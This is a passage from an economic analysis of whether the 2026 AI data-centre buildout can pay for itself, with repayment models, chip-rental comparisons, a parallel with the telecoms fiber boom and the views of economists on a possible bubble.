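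In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, though no money has come from outside the two companies. Whether the sale was worth making depends on how much the lab's customers pay for work done on those chips. If they pay $30 billion, the chipmaker has sold its products and owns part of a thriving company, but if they pay $3 billion, it has exchanged valuable chips for nearly worthless shares.

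The objection holds only if suppliers' money makes up a large part of what customers spend on computing and sales to final users are too small to replace it.

The industry replies that companies sell capacity before they switch it on. Anthropic committed to five years of rent before its TPUs arrived, and Fluidstack agreed to a ten-year lease on Lake Mariner's buildings before they were finished. NVIDIA adds that under its new partnership, outside investors will assess each project's customer and cash flow themselves.

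This reply works only if the contracts last until the debt is repaid and the tenants can earn enough to pay the rent. Chicago Booth notes that a ten-year contract gives little protection if the tenant can cancel it after 90 days. The tenant may also have misjudged how much its customers will want. "Sold" here means a lab has promised to pay for years, but most of its own customers can reduce their use within days.

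The labs' accounts are mixed on whether revenue can repay the investment. Anthropic's revenue from customers exceeded its computing costs in the third quarter. In the spring, it had too little capacity to serve those customers, and paying users ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The circular-financing objection therefore applies only weakly to Anthropic.

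The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI, whose third-quarter revenue covered less than half of its costs. Investors and lenders had to cover the remaining $10.9 billion. At that rate, NVIDIA's $30 billion would cover just over eight months of losses. If OpenAI's revenue doesn't catch up with its costs, its suppliers will have paid for a good part of their own sales.

### What one year of spending has to earn

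A rough repayment model for the $733 billion of capex in 2026 needs four assumptions:

- Equipment takes 60% of the money, and buildings and power connections take 40%. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a data center, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts computing equipment at about two thirds of construction cost.
- Equipment lasts five years and buildings last 20.
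- Investors want a return of 10% a year.
- Running costs are $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt. At Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, $733 billion builds 19.3 gigawatts, which cost about $17 billion a year to run.

The equipment costs $440 billion and depreciates by $88 billion a year. The buildings cost $293 billion and depreciate by almost $15 billion a year, which brings the annual total to about $103 billion. If the equipment lasts only three years, the annual total rises to $161 billion.

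Depreciation only returns the money. To include a return for investors, the model treats the spending like a mortgage, with equal yearly payments that cover both the original sum and the interest. For an investment K, a return r and a life of n years, the payment is:

K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With r = 10%, the equipment has to bring in $116 billion a year for five years and the buildings $34 billion a year for 20 years. Revenue also has to cover running costs.

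| Life of equipment | Depreciation | Payment with 10% return | Total with running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $161 billion | $211 billion | $229 billion |
| 5 years | $103 billion | $150 billion | $168 billion |
| 7 years | $77 billion | $125 billion | $142 billion |

The five-year total depends more on how long the equipment lasts than on the return investors demand. Lowering the return from 10% to 8% reduces the total by about $10 billion, while shortening the equipment's life from five years to three raises it by $61 billion.

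The model also assumes that income stays level, but older chips normally earn less as better ones arrive. If the equipment's income falls 20% each year, the first-year total needed to repay the same investment rises from $168 billion to about $217 billion.

Spending in other years must be repaid too. On the same assumptions, the roughly $410 billion that the four companies spent in 2025 would have to bring in $94 billion a year. Analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend $1.08 trillion in 2027, more than double what they forecast a year earlier, according to Euronews (2026). That would have to bring in another $247 billion a year, although the forecast may cover more than four companies. By 2028, the spending from 2025 through 2027 would have to bring in about $510 billion a year in total.

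### Why $105 billion is the wrong comparison

OpenAI and Anthropic's $105 billion run rate doesn't cover the same businesses as the $168 billion, so the $63 billion difference doesn't measure a shortfall.

The hyperscalers' capex also pays for advertising systems, ordinary cloud services and their own products. Meta can recover the cost of a data center by using it to choose better advertisements, without selling any tokens. If inference accounts for $400 billion of the capex, probably an overestimate, then inference has to earn about $92 billion a year and the other businesses have to earn the rest.

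Only the part of the labs' revenue that they spend on computing also helps to repay the companies that own the data center equipment. At the third-quarter ratio, Anthropic spends about $58 of every $100 it receives from customers on computing, and some of that is counted again as revenue at Google or Amazon. If every buyer of computing spent the same share of its revenue on it as Anthropic, final customers would have to spend about $288 billion a year to provide the $168 billion.

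But the $58 can also be too low, because OpenAI pays for computing with money from investors as well as customers. The investor-funded payments also count as cloud revenue, for as long as investors are willing to provide the money.

Cloud revenue is a better test because it goes to a company that owns data centers. Gerut reports that Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion. That is an increase of over $15 billion a quarter, or $60 billion a year. In the five-year model, repaying Alphabet's 2026 capex of about $200 billion would take $46 billion a year.

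This is the most encouraging evidence that the spending can pay for itself, but the surplus is smaller than it looks. The extra $60 billion also has to pay for staff, software and the data centers Alphabet built before 2026, and part of it comes from Anthropic. Google Cloud's profit margin rose to 36.2% after depreciation, but that depreciation doesn't include chips Alphabet has yet to install. If Alphabet spends $300 billion in 2027, it will need a further $69 billion a year. Investors also worry that AI is taking business from Google's search engine, whose revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. If they are right, some of the new income only replaces income lost from search.

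### How long chips earn money

A chip stays in use as long as somebody will pay more than it costs to run. Repaying its buyer takes far more revenue than that, so a chip can keep working long after it stops earning enough to justify its purchase price.

Optimists point to NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020. NVIDIA reports that customers still use it commercially and are signing new multiyear contracts, which could extend its life toward a decade. Hepp, writing for Chicago Booth, is more pessimistic, arguing that faster chips displace old ones every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

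The A100's long service shows less than NVIDIA suggests. At Epoch AI's running cost of $0.9 billion per gigawatt and about 1,600 watts per chip, an H100 costs roughly 16 cents an hour to run. An owner earning 20 cents an hour from it would keep it running even if it would never earn back its purchase price. But where power is scarce, owners may retire chips that still cover their running costs, because a newer chip can do far more with the same electricity.

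Rental prices are better evidence. According to NVIDIA, the price of a one-year rental of an H100, which it launched in 2022, rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The median price without a long contract rose from about $2.00 to $2.70 between October and June. The newer B200 rented for between $5.30 and $7.05. NVIDIA has an interest in showing that its chips hold their value, and its comparison leaves out the H100's first three years. Still, H100 rents rose by more than a third while newer chips were available.

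The repayment model gives a rent to compare with these prices. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing, including the buildings. The table shows how much that capacity must earn to cover its running costs and repay the investment with a 10% return, and the share of time it must be rented out to break even.

| Life of equipment | Needed per hour | Time rented at $1.70 | Time rented at $2.35 |
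|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.78 | over 100% | 76% |
| 5 years | $1.31 | 77% | 56% |
| 7 years | $1.11 | 65% | 47% |

If the equipment lasted only three years, an owner could make a good return at March 2026 rents, but at October 2025 rents would lose money even if the chips were rented out every hour. The calculation is rough, because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips and a neocloud also has to pay for sales, software and support. But the five-month rise in rents is enough to turn a bad investment into a good one, and rents can fall just as quickly.

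Rents for old chips rose because computing capacity was scarce. If demand grows more slowly than the supply of new chips, owners of old chips will have to cut their rents.

The assumed life of a chip also affects reported profits. If the four companies depreciate equipment over five years but it lasts only three, they would overstate their combined annual profit by about $59 billion on the 2026 spending alone, and would have to write off the difference later.

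### The telecoms comparison

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable and built much more than their customers needed. According to Duke University, many of these investments never made a profit for their original backers, but they made internet access much cheaper. If AI follows the same pattern, it could transform the economy while the investors who paid for its data centers lose money.

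The AI buildout is already larger than the telecoms boom as a share of US GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that telecoms investment averaged 0.8% of GDP from 1996 to 2003. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centers and their equipment at about 2.5%, or $840 billion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft projects an average of 3.6% through 2032, a larger share than the US spent on railroads, canals or highways during their booms. That projection assumes developers finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by then.

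A glut of AI chips would leave less of lasting use than the glut of fiber did. Fiber laid in 2000 could still carry traffic 20 years later, when there was plenty of traffic to carry. Most of the money in a data center goes into equipment that may be out of date in five years. If AI companies failed in 2029, whoever bought their assets would get useful buildings and power connections, but the chips bought in 2026 would be near the end of their useful lives.

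In other ways the comparison favors AI. Telecoms companies built networks for traffic that had not arrived, while in 2026 Anthropic paid extra for computing because it had too little. Alphabet and Meta also have large, profitable businesses that can absorb the losses from a bad investment. But neoclouds and the special-purpose companies that own Anthropic's chips look more like the telecoms borrowers, because they have no other business to cover losses.

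### The dispute over a bubble

Benaich is the most confident of the participants. He says the investment is needed to meet "gigantic demand for intelligence", and he sees NVIDIA's partnership as a way for developers to concentrate on sites, permits and power.

Stanford University's AI100 project, which asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years, takes a gloomier view in its November 2026 report. The panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*) and argues that AI's economic effect does not show up in national statistics or in companies' returns. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and they attribute the recent pickup mostly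 to older causes.

These findings are more about the people who buy AI than the people who sell computing. Google Cloud's results show that some data center owners already earn a lot, but that may not last if their customers see no benefit.

Users can also gain a great deal that investors never collect. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026, generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to American consumers than they paid for it. Providers can't use that value to repay loans unless they find a way to charge for it.

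Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one without the surge in data center spending. He estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, the surge had added 1.3% of GDP to investment but raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because he assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports. Rising share prices also made people richer, and their extra spending brought the total effect to about 0.6%. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

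None of this shows whether the investment will be repaid. Building a data center raises GDP by the same amount even if the center then sits empty. Furman's model is more useful for estimating the damage if the investment isn't repaid. In the model, if construction stopped and AI shares lost their gains, economic growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, which is well short of a recession.

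The Chicago Booth article describes a harsher test, in which AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Lenders would then lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or about 6% to 13% of the AI debt in Hepp's estimate. Most of the loss would fall on private credit funds, and through them on pension plans and endowments. Banks would lose less than in 2008, because they usually have the first claim on repayment.

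Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment that companies plan through 2027. They warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if expected profits don't grow to match. The estimate measures the size of the companies' bet, which is weak evidence that the bet will succeed.

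Several things that investors can already watch would help to settle the matter:

| What to watch | Would suggest repayment | Would suggest overbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| H100-level rents as new capacity opens | They stay above about $1.30 an hour | They fall well below it within a few years |
| OpenAI's costs | Customers pay a growing share | Suppliers and investors keep paying half |
| Long leases | Tenants pay and renew | Tenants leave and guarantors have to pay |
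| Cloud profits | Margins hold as depreciation rises | Companies write off chips early |
| Businesses that buy AI | More than 37% report an effect on profit | The share stays flat and budgets shrink |

Rents and cloud margins will probably be the first to show whether revenue can repay the investment, because companies report them within months. The leases will take much longer, since Meta's first chance to leave Hyperion comes in 2033. Losses on private loans could also stay hidden for some time, because the loans are rarely sold and lenders can renegotiate them in private.
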